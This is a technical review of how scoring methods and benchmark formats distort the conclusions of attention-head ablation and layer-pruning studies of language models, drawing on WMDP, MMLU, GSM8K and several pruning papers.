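WMDP is a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Bair and colleagues looked for attention heads that this knowledge depends on. In Llama-3.2-3B, they found two heads in the first layer, L0H14 and L0H16. Removing either one lowers the scores on all three parts of WMDP to about 25%. Removing L0H22 from Llama-3.2-1B does the same.

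The table compares L0H14 with L1H31, the head in Llama-3.1-8B whose removal reduces the GSM8K score to nearly zero. The scoring column gives the defaults of the LM Evaluation Harness. HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short programming tasks.

| Benchmark | Default scoring | 3B, intact | 3B, without L0H14 | 8B, intact | 8B, without L1H31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | letter | 64.5 | 23.4 | 72.5 | 72.6 |
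| WMDP chemistry | letter | 45.1 | 24.8 | 53.2 | 52.8 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | letter | 40.7 | 25.6 | 45.9 | 46.2 |
| MMLU | letter | 60.4 | 23.7 | 68.0 | 67.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | answer text | 46.4 | 46.8 | 55.2 | 22.4 |
| HellaSwag | answer text | 70.5 | 69.0 | 79.3 | 31.5 |
| BoolQ | answer text | 78.4 | 73.0 | 84.1 | 61.8 |
| Arithmetic | likelihood of the one right answer | 68.3 | 70.5 | 85.3 | 0.0 |
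| GSM8K | free generation | 65.7 | 64.4 | 78.5 | 1.3 |
| HumanEval | free generation | 51.2 | 50.6 | 68.3 | 0.0 |
| MBPP | free generation | 46.2 | 45.4 | 58.4 | 44.8 |

Removing the attention head L0H14 could easily produce a false positive in a study that uses WMDP as its target and HellaSwag, BoolQ and ARC-Challenge as specificity controls. The biology score falls from 64.5% to 23.4%, while the three controls lose about two points on average. By the usual standard, this result cleanly localises dangerous biological knowledge to one head out of 672. A developer might even conclude that deleting the head makes the model safe.

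The fall on MMLU makes that reading doubtful, since most of MMLU has nothing to do with weapons. The head also seems unlikely to support factual knowledge in general, because the score on ARC-Challenge, which consists of science questions, didn't fall. Bair and colleagues note that WMDP and MMLU have very similar structures and suggest that the head helps the model handle that format. If so, the model without L0H14 may still be able to explain in writing whatever it knew about pathogens. Asking it the WMDP questions without options would test this directly.

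L1H31 is an example of the opposite error. Without this head, the model solves almost no GSM8K problems and none of the HumanEval tasks. But removing it changes the MMLU score by 0.2 points, well within the noise, and barely changes the WMDP score, so a researcher who ran only those two benchmarks would conclude that the head does nothing important.

MMLU gives a false negative if its score is taken to mean that the head doesn't matter to the model. But the score may correctly indicate that the model still has its factual knowledge, since the model could hardly score 67.8% without recognising the correct options. In that case, ARC-Challenge's fall to 22.4% is the misleading result, because it looks like a total loss of science knowledge.

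The results for L1H31 also count against the simplest argument for generative benchmarks. Without L1H31, the model kept about three quarters of its MBPP score, and its score on a rhyming test did not fall. A study using only those two generative tests would have missed most of the damage, but HellaSwag, a classification benchmark, would have revealed it.

### Does the scoring method explain the pattern?

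Removing L0H14 reduces accuracy on every letter-scored benchmark in the table to about chance and leaves accuracy on the answer-text ones mostly intact. Removing L1H31 does the reverse. This fits the hypothesis that L0H14 helps the model answer by letter and L1H31 helps with something that answer-text scoring requires. Subject matter explains the pattern less well, because MMLU and ARC-Challenge both include school science but give very different results.

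Bair and colleagues used tasks from the harness but don't say how they scored each one. The explanation and the scoring column rest on the assumption that they kept the default scoring.

Their results for two other heads show that scoring can't be the whole explanation. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing L0H23 lowers HellaSwag from 70.5% to 32.9% and BoolQ from 78.4% to 61.3%, but lowers ARC-Challenge by only 1.7 points. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing L0H31 lowers HellaSwag by 32.4 points and ARC-Challenge by 3.5. All three benchmarks use answer-text scoring by default, so something else must separate ARC-Challenge from the other two. Prompt layout is one candidate, since an ARC prompt is a short question followed by "Answer:", while HellaSwag has the model continue a description. HumanEval and MBPP also present their tasks differently from each other, which might be why removing L1H31 affects one so much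 more than the other.

The comparison between MMLU and ARC-Challenge therefore mixes at least three differences: the questions, the prompt layout and the strings that the program scores. A cleaner experiment would remove L1H31 and score the same ARC questions in three ways: by letter, by answer text after a prompt that lists the options, and by answer text after a prompt that doesn't. If accuracy held up only when letters were scored, the scored string would be responsible. The layout would be responsible if accuracy held up in both versions that list the options.

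Model size may matter too. Bair and colleagues found nothing like L0H14 in Llama-3.1-8B, where removing the five heads they had picked out for each part of WMDP lowered the score by at most 3.2 points. The larger model may spread binding over more heads or have backups for it. If so, this kind of false positive is mainly a risk with small models, which also take the least compute to ablate.

### Answering from the options alone

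The list of options gives a model information that it would not have when writing freely. In a maths question, the model can check the options instead of solving the problem. For example, it can find which number satisfies 3*x* + 7 = 25 by trying the four options in turn. An ablation that damages algebra but spares multiplication and addition might barely change the model's score.

Models can answer some multiple-choice questions from the options alone. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four models only the options from ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model scored higher than it would have by always giving the most common answer, by up to 33 points. They found no sign that memorised test questions alone explained this, and the models could sometimes infer the missing question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms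 Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak and colleagues (2025) likewise found that models can often answer questions from popular benchmarks without seeing the questions.

Chandak and colleagues propose an alternative called answer matching. The model answers without seeing options, and a second model judges whether the answer means the same as a reference answer. On two hard benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, the second model's judgments agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Multiple-choice scores agreed with the graders much less well, and several models changed rank when they answered without options.

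In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) studied when the options help by testing 25 models on 15 benchmarks and varying whether a model could reason before or after it saw them. When models reasoned only beforehand, their multiple-choice scores were still a good guide to their free-text scores. Large models that could reason after seeing the options scored well above their free-text level. Researchers can reduce this gap by withholding the options until the model has finished reasoning.

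These three studies tested intact models, so they apply only indirectly to ablation. If an ablated model can still use clues in the options, it will score above chance even after losing all the relevant knowledge. An ablation could also damage the model's ability to use clues, which would lower its score even if it lost no knowledge. Giving both the intact and the ablated model the options without the question would show how much of each score could come from these clues.

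Models also favour some options for reasons unrelated to their content. Wong and colleagues summarise earlier findings that answers shift with the letter, the order of the options, the symbols used as labels and the length of the options. Tulchinskii and colleagues measured how often models still answer correctly after the options are reshuffled. Llama-3-8B answered 60.3% of MMLU questions correctly, but only 50.4% correctly both before and after the option texts were reshuffled, so about one in six of its correct answers depended on the position of the options.

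An ablation can change a model's preferences among the answer letters. In LLaMA2-7B, one of the best select-and-copy heads favours A and D, and another of the best favours B and C. Removing one of them might tilt the model towards the other's letters. The score would then fall on some questions and perhaps rise on others, depending on which letter is correct.

### A benchmark's name and the abilities behind it

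In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) used ablation to find which abilities each benchmark depends on. They defined ten abilities, such as deductive reasoning, quantitative reasoning and long-term knowledge recall, and had a language model write 2,000 questions for each. For each ability, they estimated which MLP weights mattered most for its questions, zeroed the top 1.024%, and ran the ablated model on ten benchmarks. They measured the impact of each ablation as the drop in score divided by the intact model's margin above chance, the same adjustment for guessing that Wen and colleagues made. An impact of 1 means the ablation removed the whole margin above chance, and 0 means it had no effect.

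Most benchmarks depended on several abilities, and often the main one wasn't the ability their name suggests. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GSM8K depended most on long-term knowledge recall and on understanding how things relate, and only moderately on quantitative reasoning. Two benchmarks of everyday and factual knowledge also depended on very different abilities. CommonsenseQA, which has five options, depended most on inductive reasoning. Natural Questions Open, which requires a written answer, depended on temporal reasoning and knowledge recall, among others. The model scored 77.1% on CommonsenseQA and 17.9% on Natural Questions Open. Kim and colleagues think this gap is too large for the easier format to explain, but the questions also differ, so the comparison can't show how much the format contributes.

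It is difficult to settle the argument over formats with these profiles because all the questions that define the ten abilities have four options. The weights labelled "quantitative reasoning" are therefore those that matter for multiple-choice questions about quantities, and some of them may help with choosing among options in general. Ten experts matched sample questions to the intended ability 92.2% of the time. This shows that people think the questions test the intended abilities, but it doesn't show which weights the model uses for the reasoning.

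Some results cast doubt on the labels. Zeroing the "quantitative reasoning" weights lowered GSM8K from 77.3% to 74.2%, an impact of 0.04, and Natural Questions Open from 17.9% to 13.6%, an impact of 0.24. It is odd that a loss of quantitative reasoning would hurt factual questions six times as much as maths problems. Perhaps the weights do something more general, or perhaps the score on a strict exact-match test is easily disturbed when it starts low.

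Kim and colleagues' method is in one respect less exposed to format effects than head ablation, because it zeroes only MLP weights, and the work on letter answers suggests that attention heads do most of the binding of letters to options. But Lieberum and colleagues found MLPs in Chinchilla that strongly favoured one or two letters, so leaving attention alone doesn't remove the problem entirely.

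### Repairing the multiple-choice test

Several of these faults can be fixed without giving up multiple choice. In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) would prefer models to construct and explain their answers, but they also list fixes from educational testing, such as rules for writing better questions and wrong options, scoring that discourages guessing, and statistical methods for finding questions that separate strong candidates from weak ones.

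Shuffling the options and averaging over the orders reduces the effect of a model's preference for a letter or position. Wiegreffe and colleagues put the correct answer in each of the four positions in turn, so a model that always answers "A" scores exactly 25%. But shuffling can't detect a head like L0H14, because a model that has lost binding will score about 25% in every order.

To detect a format head, a researcher needs a control, such as Colors, that uses the same format but requires no knowledge. If removing a head drops both WMDP and Colors to chance, the head probably supports the format. If WMDP falls and Colors stays near 100%, the loss is more likely to involve the subject matter. Colors has only 105 test questions, but that is enough to distinguish 25% accuracy from 100%. The control isn't perfect, since removing a head that helps the model read or copy from the prompt would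 also lower the Colors score.

Another easy check is to run the same questions with both letter scoring and answer-text scoring, which would have pointed to a problem with the results for both L0H14 and L1H31. Both checks still test recognition rather than recall. A model that passes them may be unable to write the answer itself, and only a test without options can measure that ability.

Sometimes researchers want to study recognition. A model that sorts messages into fixed categories, or picks the better of two drafts, has to compare candidates and report a choice. An ablation that breaks the comparison removes the ability that matters, even if the model can still write fluently about each candidate. Multiple-choice benchmarks also suit research on binding. Lieberum and colleagues chose MMLU because they wanted to know how a model gets from an answer to its letter. A generative benchmark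 would be of little use for that, because removing L0H14 lowered GSM8K by only 1.3 points.

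## How the scoring method changes which layers look necessary

In March 2024, two papers reported that a large language model could lose a quarter or more of its layers, nearly all of them deep (nearer the output), and still answer exam questions almost as well as before. Both papers studied pruning, which permanently deletes parts of a model to make it smaller and faster. Their results suggested that deep layers do little, but both papers relied mainly on multiple-choice tests, and the pruned models in both did badly on grade-school maths. Later studies have examined whether the layers were redundant or the tests failed to measure what they do.

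### The case for redundant layers

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, started from the residual connection. If a run of layers adds very little to the vector passing through it, deleting the run should do little harm, because the next layer still receives roughly the vector it expects. To find such a run, they compared the vector *x* that enters a block of layers with the vector *y* that leaves it, at the last token of a text:

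distance = (1/π) arccos(*x* · *y* / (|*x*| |*y*|))

The distance is zero if the two vectors point the same way and one half if they are at right angles. Gromov and colleagues deleted the block with the smallest average distance, then "healed" the model by fine-tuning it briefly on ordinary web text.

They did this to seven models with between 2.7 and 70 billion parameters and tested them mainly on MMLU and BoolQ. MMLU accuracy stayed nearly flat until they had removed about half the layers in the Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B or 20% in the Qwen models, and then fell abruptly to chance. The healed models' loss on ordinary text, which measures how badly they predict the next token, rose steadily as more layers were removed, even while MMLU accuracy hardly changed.

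In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a similar measure called Block Influence, which is one minus the average cosine similarity between the vectors entering and leaving a layer. Cosine similarity is the fraction inside the arccos above. They deleted the layers with the lowest Block Influence and, in their main experiments, did not retrain the models. Llama-2-7B lost nine of its 32 layers, numbers 21 to 29, and Llama-2-13B lost ten of its 40. On average, the two models kept 88% and 92% of their scores, respectively, on 11 multiple-choice benchmarks.

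| Benchmark | Score from guessing | 7B, intact | 7B, pruned | 13B, intact | 13B, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 45.4 | 44.0 | 55.0 | 54.7 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 71.3 | 53.0 | 74.8 | 66.6 |
| BoolQ | 62 for always "yes" | 71.6 | 74.7 | 82.4 | 62.5 |
| GSM8K | near 0 | 15.7 | 1.6 | 28.9 | 2.4 |

Part of that average retention comes from guessing. The pruned 13B model's BoolQ score counts as 76% retained, but always answering "yes" would score about the same. Pruned models may actually do this. When Men and colleagues deleted 31% of Mamba-2.8B, a non-transformer model, the pruned model scored 62.17% on BoolQ, which is exactly the share of questions whose answer is "yes".

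Guessing can't explain the MMLU results, however, because the 7B model kept 93% of its margin above chance and the 13B model kept 99%. These models can still pick the right answer to an exam question without the deleted layers.

### What the pruned models could not write

The same pruned models could solve almost no GSM8K problems. Men and colleagues attributed this to errors that accumulate as a model generates text. They then tried a variant, ShortGPT-gen, that skips the chosen layers for prompt tokens but uses every layer for generated tokens. GSM8K accuracy recovered to 14.7% for the 7B model and 26.9% for the 13B model, close to the unpruned models' scores.

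This is good evidence that the layers aren't redundant. The model hardly needs them to read a maths problem, but it does need them to write the solution. The result is weaker evidence that errors accumulate. ShortGPT-gen restores the missing layers at exactly the positions where the model does its arithmetic, so the score would recover whether the layers keep errors from accumulating or calculate the numbers.

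Some of the drop in generative scores probably came from models failing to give a recognisable answer rather than from a loss of reasoning. Men and colleagues ran StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of inference, as a generative task, and the pruned 7B model fell from 51.5% to 30.3%. Guessing would get about half of the questions right, so the intact model had almost no measurable ability to lose, and a score of 30% suggests that the pruned model often gave no recognisable answer.

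Gromov and colleagues considered two explanations for why pruning hurts some tasks and not others. Deep layers might do complicated computations such as reasoning, or a pruned model might fail whenever it has to write many tokens before answering. They tested Llama-2-70B on GSM8K, HellaSwag, and a version of MMLU in which the model writes its reasoning before answering. Accuracy on GSM8K and HellaSwag fell as soon as they removed any layers, while accuracy on the written version of MMLU stayed flat over a wide range of pruning, much like ordinary MMLU.

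That result suggests that generative tests do not always expose more damage than multiple-choice ones. Scores fell at once on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice benchmark, but held up on MMLU with written reasoning. The written MMLU is less sensitive than it looks, because the intact model scored only about 43% on it, against 69% without written reasoning. That left 18 points above guessing instead of 44, so the same proportional loss would produce a much smaller drop. Still, a model that could no longer write coherently should have fallen below 25%, since many of its replies would contain no answer to mark, so some pruned models can evidently still write at length.

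### A layer that changes little can still matter

HellaSwag scores may have fallen early because of how the layers were chosen for removal. Both pruning papers assumed that a layer matters little if it barely changes the direction of the vector passing through it. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues tested that assumption in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) and found it unreliable.

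Block Influence can be close to zero for a layer the model needs. Suppose the vector entering a layer is (100, 0) and the layer adds (0, 1), where the second number records whether the answer is "yes". The cosine similarity between input and output is 100/√10,001, or about 0.99995, so Block Influence is about 0.00005. If a later layer multiplies the second number by 1,000, the model's answer may depend entirely on that change. Hinostroza and colleagues proved more generally that, for any set of distinct inputs, one can construct a transformer that answers all of them correctly but gets all of them wrong when its lowest-scoring layer is removed, however close to zero that layer's score is.

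A constructed transformer only proves that cosine similarity can misjudge a layer's importance, so the study also removed layers from three real models and measured performance on ten datasets. The correlation between similarity scores and changes in performance was −0.46 for Pythia, −0.23 for Mistral and −0.15 for OLMo, where −1 would be a perfect linear match. Layer 16 of OLMo looked unimportant by cosine similarity, but removing it cut accuracy by an average of 66% and reduced accuracy on ARC-Challenge to chance.

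They propose measuring the damage from removing a layer directly, as the drop in accuracy divided by the intact model's margin above chance. A negative value means the model did better without the layer. Wen and Kim adjusted for guessing in the same way.

Hinostroza and colleagues then repeated Gromov and colleagues' test on Llama-3-8B. Deleting layers by cosine similarity produced the familiar pattern, in which MMLU accuracy stayed high at first while accuracy fell on HellaSwag and especially on GSM8K. They also deleted layers one at a time, each time choosing the layer whose removal least reduced accuracy on the task's own training questions. With this method, HellaSwag accuracy stayed above 75% with 22% of the layers gone, but GSM8K accuracy fell after only about two deletions.

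So HellaSwag accuracy had fallen early in pruning largely because cosine similarity picked the wrong layers to remove. With better choices, both multiple-choice benchmarks tolerate pruning, but GSM8K still doesn't. GSM8K does seem to depend on most of the model's layers, since the layers removed for each task were the ones it needed least. These results can't show whether that is because GSM8K requires maths, several steps, or writing.

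What an accuracy drop shows depends on the test used to measure it. Llama-3-8B averaged 70.0% on eight classification benchmarks before pruning. After Hinostroza and colleagues deleted a quarter of the model, it averaged 63.2% when they chose the layers by accuracy on ARC-Easy and 50.2% when they used C4, a collection of web text. None of the eight benchmarks requires a written solution, so a high average does not mean that the pruned model can still write one. Choosing layers by accuracy is also slow. Pruning a quarter of the model this way took 4.6 hours on average, compared with about nine minutes using cosine similarity.

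Fine-tuning after pruning can hide which layers mattered. Hinostroza and colleagues found that after fine-tuning, a model that had lost a random quarter of its layers did about as well as one that had lost a carefully chosen quarter. Clear differences appeared only when they removed half the layers. Good scores after moderate pruning and fine-tuning therefore show that a model can perform well with fewer layers, but they are little evidence of what the deleted layers did.

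### The same questions under three scoring methods

In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of scoring by using the same MMLU questions with three scoring methods. They removed one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, then scored each resulting model by comparing the likelihoods of the answer options, by scoring the answer as a continuation of the text, and by letting the model write until it reached a final answer. The first two methods probably correspond to letter scoring and answer-text scoring, since the LM Evaluation Harness offers MMLU in both forms.

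When Song and colleagues scored the model with either likelihood method, removing the earliest layers did most of the damage. Removing middle and deeper layers also lowered accuracy substantially when the model had to generate its answers. This suggests that the model needs layers throughout its depth, but a researcher who looked only at likelihood would conclude that it can spare almost any layer after the first few.

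Song and colleagues made the cleanest comparison available because they used both likelihood and generative scoring on the same model, missing the same layer, with the same questions. If removing a middle layer lowers the generative score but not the likelihood score, the difference must come from the scoring method or the prompt that goes with it. Comparing MMLU with GSM8K doesn't isolate the scoring method, because the benchmarks also differ in subject, number of steps, starting accuracy and guessing floor, any of which could explain a difference.

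Guessing can't explain the flat line either. On a four-option test it hides only about a quarter of a loss, so a substantial loss would still lower the score.

Song and colleagues conclude that likelihood scores greatly underestimate how fragile a pruned model is, which is right for anyone who wants the model to write. Their results give weaker support to their inference that reasoning over several steps and staying consistent over a long answer require the whole depth of the network. If the pruned model still ranks the correct option first as often as before, it has kept the knowledge needed to recognise it. Its written answers may fail because it can no longer reason in writing, because it no longer puts its answer in the expected form, or because it keeps writing after the answer. Sorting the failed replies into wrong answers and replies with no readable answer would help to separate these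 possibilities.

Many MMLU questions ask "which of the following" is true and make no sense without the options, so the prompt probably listed them even when the model had to write its answer. If so, the generative test was harder because the model had to produce the answer, not because it had to recall it unaided. The middle and deep layers may support writing in general without holding any of the knowledge that MMLU tests.

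These results also seem to conflict with the flat written MMLU scores of Gromov and colleagues, but the studies differed in several ways. Llama-2-70B has 80 layers and may be able to lose more of them than a model with 32 or 36. Gromov and colleagues also chose a block that changed the vector as little as possible, while Song and colleagues removed every layer in turn, including ones that no pruning method would pick. Healing could also have repaired a model's ability to write out an answer. Nobody has run the three scoring methods on healed models of both sizes, which would show how much each of these differences matters.

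### Is knowledge shallow and reasoning deep?

Song and colleagues then argue that knowledge and retrieval depend on shallow layers, while reasoning depends heavily on deeper ones. Their evidence for the first claim comes mostly from tests scored by likelihood. Removing an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered standard accuracy on HellaSwag by up to 30 points, while removing a middle or late one had almost no effect. On a retrieval task, where the model must find the value for a given key, removing one of the first few layers lowered the score by up to 80 points, and removing any other layer had little effect.

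The evidence that reasoning depends on deep layers comes from GSM8K, which was scored by generation. In Qwen3-8B, ablating any of several layers, such as 6, 23 or 35, lowered the score sharply, by more than 50 points in the worst case. But the task and the scoring method changed together, so the GSM8K result can't by itself show that reasoning is what makes deep layers necessary. The MMLU experiment had already found that switching from likelihood to generation makes deeper layers look necessary, even with identical questions.

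MathQA comes closer to separating the two, because it tests maths with multiple-choice questions. Removing early layers of Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by at most 6 points, or 8 on a second likelihood-based measure, and smaller losses continued into the middle layers. Scoring can't be assumed to explain the whole difference between these drops and the 50-point falls on GSM8K, because the two benchmarks contain different problems and MathQA scores have less room to fall. MathQA has five options per question, so guessing gives 20% accuracy. If the intact model scores around 40%, as models of this size tend to, a drop of 6 to 8 points is about a third of its margin above chance.

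The spread of losses into the middle layers suggests that, even with likelihood scoring, maths depends on more of the network than HellaSwag does. To measure how much generation adds, a researcher could add four answer options to GSM8K problems, or remove the options from MathQA, and repeat the ablations.

Generative benchmarks do not always make deep layers look the most necessary either. When Song and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K with written reasoning, ablating shallow and middle layers caused the largest falls in score, of 60 points or more. The deeper layers had a smaller, stabilising role. This result is hard to reconcile with the paper's general claim that reasoning relies on deep layers, and it suggests that Qwen and Llama rely on different layers for reasoning.

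Results for layer 35 of Qwen3-8B need particular care because it is the model's last layer. Song and colleagues disabled its attention heads one at a time and found a few "reasoning heads" whose removal lowered the GSM8K score by about 60 points, while removing most of the others made little difference. But no later layer processes the output of these heads, so they can only influence which token the model writes next. They could be essential for writing down a result that earlier layers have already worked out. Gromov and colleagues found that the final layer is an exception even among deep layers, and advise against ever deleting it.

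The evidence for reasoning heads is even weaker in a Llama model distilled from a stronger reasoning model. Disabling single heads in layers 12, 18 and 30 lowered GSM8K accuracy by at most about 3, 1.5 and 0.8 points, respectively. Even on all 1,319 test problems, a score between 50% and 80% has a standard error of more than a point, and picking the worst of 32 heads in each layer makes a large drop by chance more likely. The two smaller drops could easily be noise, and the largest needs a second test on new problems.

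### What fine-tuning can restore

Retraining a model after deleting layers is another way to tell whether it lost an ability or scored worse because the test is harder. A modest amount of training should fix most of the problem if the model fails only because it no longer formats its answers properly, but it should help less if the deleted layers did calculations that the remaining ones can't do.

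Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from several models and fine-tuned the pruned models on answers generated by the intact ones. The generative tests involved solving maths and coding problems and summarising articles. When they used Block Influence to choose which layers to remove, Llama-3.1-8B kept about 90% of its original classification performance but only 63.4% of its generative performance.

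Guessing inflates the classification figure. Raw scores on the seven benchmarks average about 64% for the intact model and 58.8% after recovery, while guessing would average about 32%. After recovery, the model therefore keeps about 84% of its margin above chance. This is still well above 63.4%, so guessing explains only a small part of the gap.

However, an average over several benchmarks can hide exceptions. Qwen2.5-7B kept about 80% of its classification performance under the same treatment, but its MMLU score fell from about 74% to 40.4%. It kept only 31% of its margin above chance on MMLU, so its loss on this multiple-choice benchmark was about as large as on the generative benchmark GSM8K, where it kept 33%.

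Generative averages can mislead in the same way. After Shrestha and colleagues removed two layers from the end of Llama and fine-tuned it, the model kept 87% of its GSM8K score but only 4% of its score on XSUM, which asks for short summaries of news articles. When they chose the two layers by Block Influence instead, the model kept 93% of its GSM8K score and 98% of its XSUM score. The first model probably did badly on XSUM because it no longer wrote in a form that scores well on the test. It probably still had the reasoning needed to summarise an article, since it could still solve most of its maths problems.

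### Training on the test's own kind of problem

Shrestha and colleagues gave the pruned models a better chance by training them on GSM8K itself. The intact version of each model generated eight solutions to every problem in the training set, and the researchers trained all the weights of the pruned version on these solutions for two passes. They then graded the pruned models on the separate test problems.

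| Model | Layers removed | Before fine-tuning | Best after fine-tuning | Intact | Training solutions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 0.9 | 51.5 | 79.3 | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 2.1 | 65.2 | 89.4 | 94.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | not stated | 11.3 | 46.1 | 42.6% |

Format probably doesn't explain the missing 28 points for Llama and 24 for Qwen. Training on nearly 54,000 worked solutions should teach a model how to lay out an answer, and the table gives the highest test score at any point in training, which if anything overstates the pruned models' ability. Shrestha and colleagues also found large losses on sums whose answer is a single token, which don't require a long solution. Deleting these layers probably destroyed some of the models' ability to do maths, and the other layers didn't fully replace it.

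The score may have risen from 0.9% to 51.5% because training changed the remaining layers so that they replaced the functions of the missing ones, or because it restored access to abilities that the pruned model still had but could not use. The experiment can't show which explanation is right. In either case, 0.9% is a poor estimate of how much mathematical ability a 24-layer model can have.

Mistral's result is weaker evidence, because more than half of the solutions it was trained on were wrong. A Mistral model missing seven layers reached 28.5% with a different method, training on general instructions followed by reinforcement learning on GSM8K. The extra layer it kept may explain part of the difference, but a heavily pruned Mistral can clearly do better than 11.3%.

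Additional general training did not close the gap. For Qwen, about ten times as much data raised retention on GSM8K from 33% to 54%, but scores on one of the coding benchmarks and on summaries fell. Average retention on the generative tests therefore rose only from 47% to 48%.

Shrestha and colleagues also looked at Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth, a public model that had far more retraining. It lost half of its layers and then learned from the intact model's predictions on about 94 billion tokens. After further fine-tuning, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K, which is 49% of the original model's score, and kept 34% of the original's score on a coding benchmark. They treat this as only suggestive, because the public version had not gone through the maths and coding stages of training that its developers used before reporting stronger results. It also has about half the original's parameters, and a model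 of that size would probably do worse at maths even without pruning. A comparison with an unpruned model of the same size would show how much of the loss comes from pruning.

Longer reasoning makes pruned models look even more fragile. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) examines test-time scaling, which lets a model use more computation on a problem, for example by writing a longer chain of reasoning. Removing even very few layers could eliminate the benefit, especially when the extra computation went into longer chains, while scores on knowledge tasks stayed stable. A small amount of fine-tuning did little to restore the benefit.

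The pruned models often repeated themselves, produced less varied solutions and checked their own work less. For someone who wants a model to solve hard problems by reasoning at length, this is a loss of ability. It is less clear what this shows about the deleted layers, because a model caught in a loop will fail a long maths problem even if it can still do every step.

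## When generation overstates the damage

The main objection to using generative benchmarks in ablation studies is that a model can fail to write a correct answer for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, such as getting stuck repeating the same text. The score may then fall further than the ability did.

### Errors compound in long answers

Suppose a model gets each step of a solution right with probability *r*. If the steps are independent and one wrong step ruins the answer, the model solves an *n*-step problem with probability *r*ⁿ. The table shows the effect of an ablation that lowers *r* from 0.99 to 0.97.

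| Steps in the answer | Success at *r* = 0.99 | Success at *r* = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| 3 | 97.0% | 91.3% |
| 8 | 92.3% | 78.4% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 21.8% |

The damage per step is the same in every row, but it looks slight on a short answer and severe on a long one. A researcher who tested one ability with 3-step answers and another with 50-step answers could wrongly conclude that the ablated part matters only for the second ability.

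Compounding alone is unlikely to turn slight damage into a total collapse on GSM8K, because Cobbe and colleagues wrote its problems to take two to eight steps. A model that solves 80% of eight-step problems has an *r* of about 0.97. For its score to fall to 1%, *r* would have to fall to about 0.56, and a model that gets almost half its steps wrong has lost much of its ability.

The result is different if every token counts as a step. In a solution of 150 tokens, a fall in *r* from 0.9985 to 0.970 would cut the score from 80% to 1%. Arbuzov, Dong and Bei (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue against counting this way. They estimate that 5 to 10% of tokens depend on distant context and that the rest become easier to predict as the text goes on. That would leave about 8 to 15 decisive tokens in the solution, which is closer to the number of steps. But their argument is about intact models,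 and an ablated model may also start making mistakes on easy tokens.

The formula also assumes that *r* stays constant. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. Each model got a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, and on each turn it had to add the number for a given word to a running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns.

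Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors its history contained, the less accurate a model was at turn 100. If an ablation causes a few extra errors early in an answer, those errors may lead to more, making the score fall faster than *r*ⁿ predicts. Errors in the history did not have this effect on models that reason at length before answering.

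Assuming that errors are independent gives only a rough estimate of success on longer tasks, and the estimate can be too high or too low. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models as agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks, so under independence it should have completed 0.758⁴, or 33%, of tasks about four times as long. It completed 22.2%. But the average over all ten models fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, well above the roughly 34% that the same calculation gives.

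Self-correction reduces the compounding of errors. If a model corrects a quarter of its mistakes, a per-step reliability of 0.97 becomes 0.9775, and its success on 50-step answers rises from 21.8% to 32%. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, reports that models do not reliably correct themselves without outside feedback, and that trying can lower their accuracy. Stronger models do not always correct more of their errors either. In one comparison of three models that the survey describes, GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors and the strongest model only 16.7%. An ablation could also damage self-correction, which would lower the score even if the model calculated as well as before.

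### All-or-nothing marks

Exact-match grading gives no credit for an almost correct answer. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) used this to explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. If a model gets each token of a five-token answer right with probability *p*, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵. A steady rise in *p* from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the score from 3% to 59%.

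"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested how the choice of metric affects scores on sums answered by models in the GPT-3 family. Under exact match, scores on answers of four or five digits jumped abruptly with model size. When the same outputs were scored by how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer, they improved smoothly. The paper estimates exact-match accuracy by raising the probability of getting a single token right to the power of the number of tokens in the answer. This formula treats the tokens as independent, which the paper acknowledges they are not, but it still matched the pattern.

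In an ablation study, the same effect could make a gradual loss look like a collapse at one critical layer. If removing a single layer lowered *p* slightly in most cases and somewhat more in one, exact match would exaggerate the difference. Multiple-choice grading has the same problem, because the grade jumps from 0 to 1 when the right option becomes the most probable. More than 92% of the emergent abilities identified on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under either this grade or exact match. In LaMDA, a family of Google models, jumps under the multiple-choice grade disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score, a continuous measure based on the probabilities the model gives the options.

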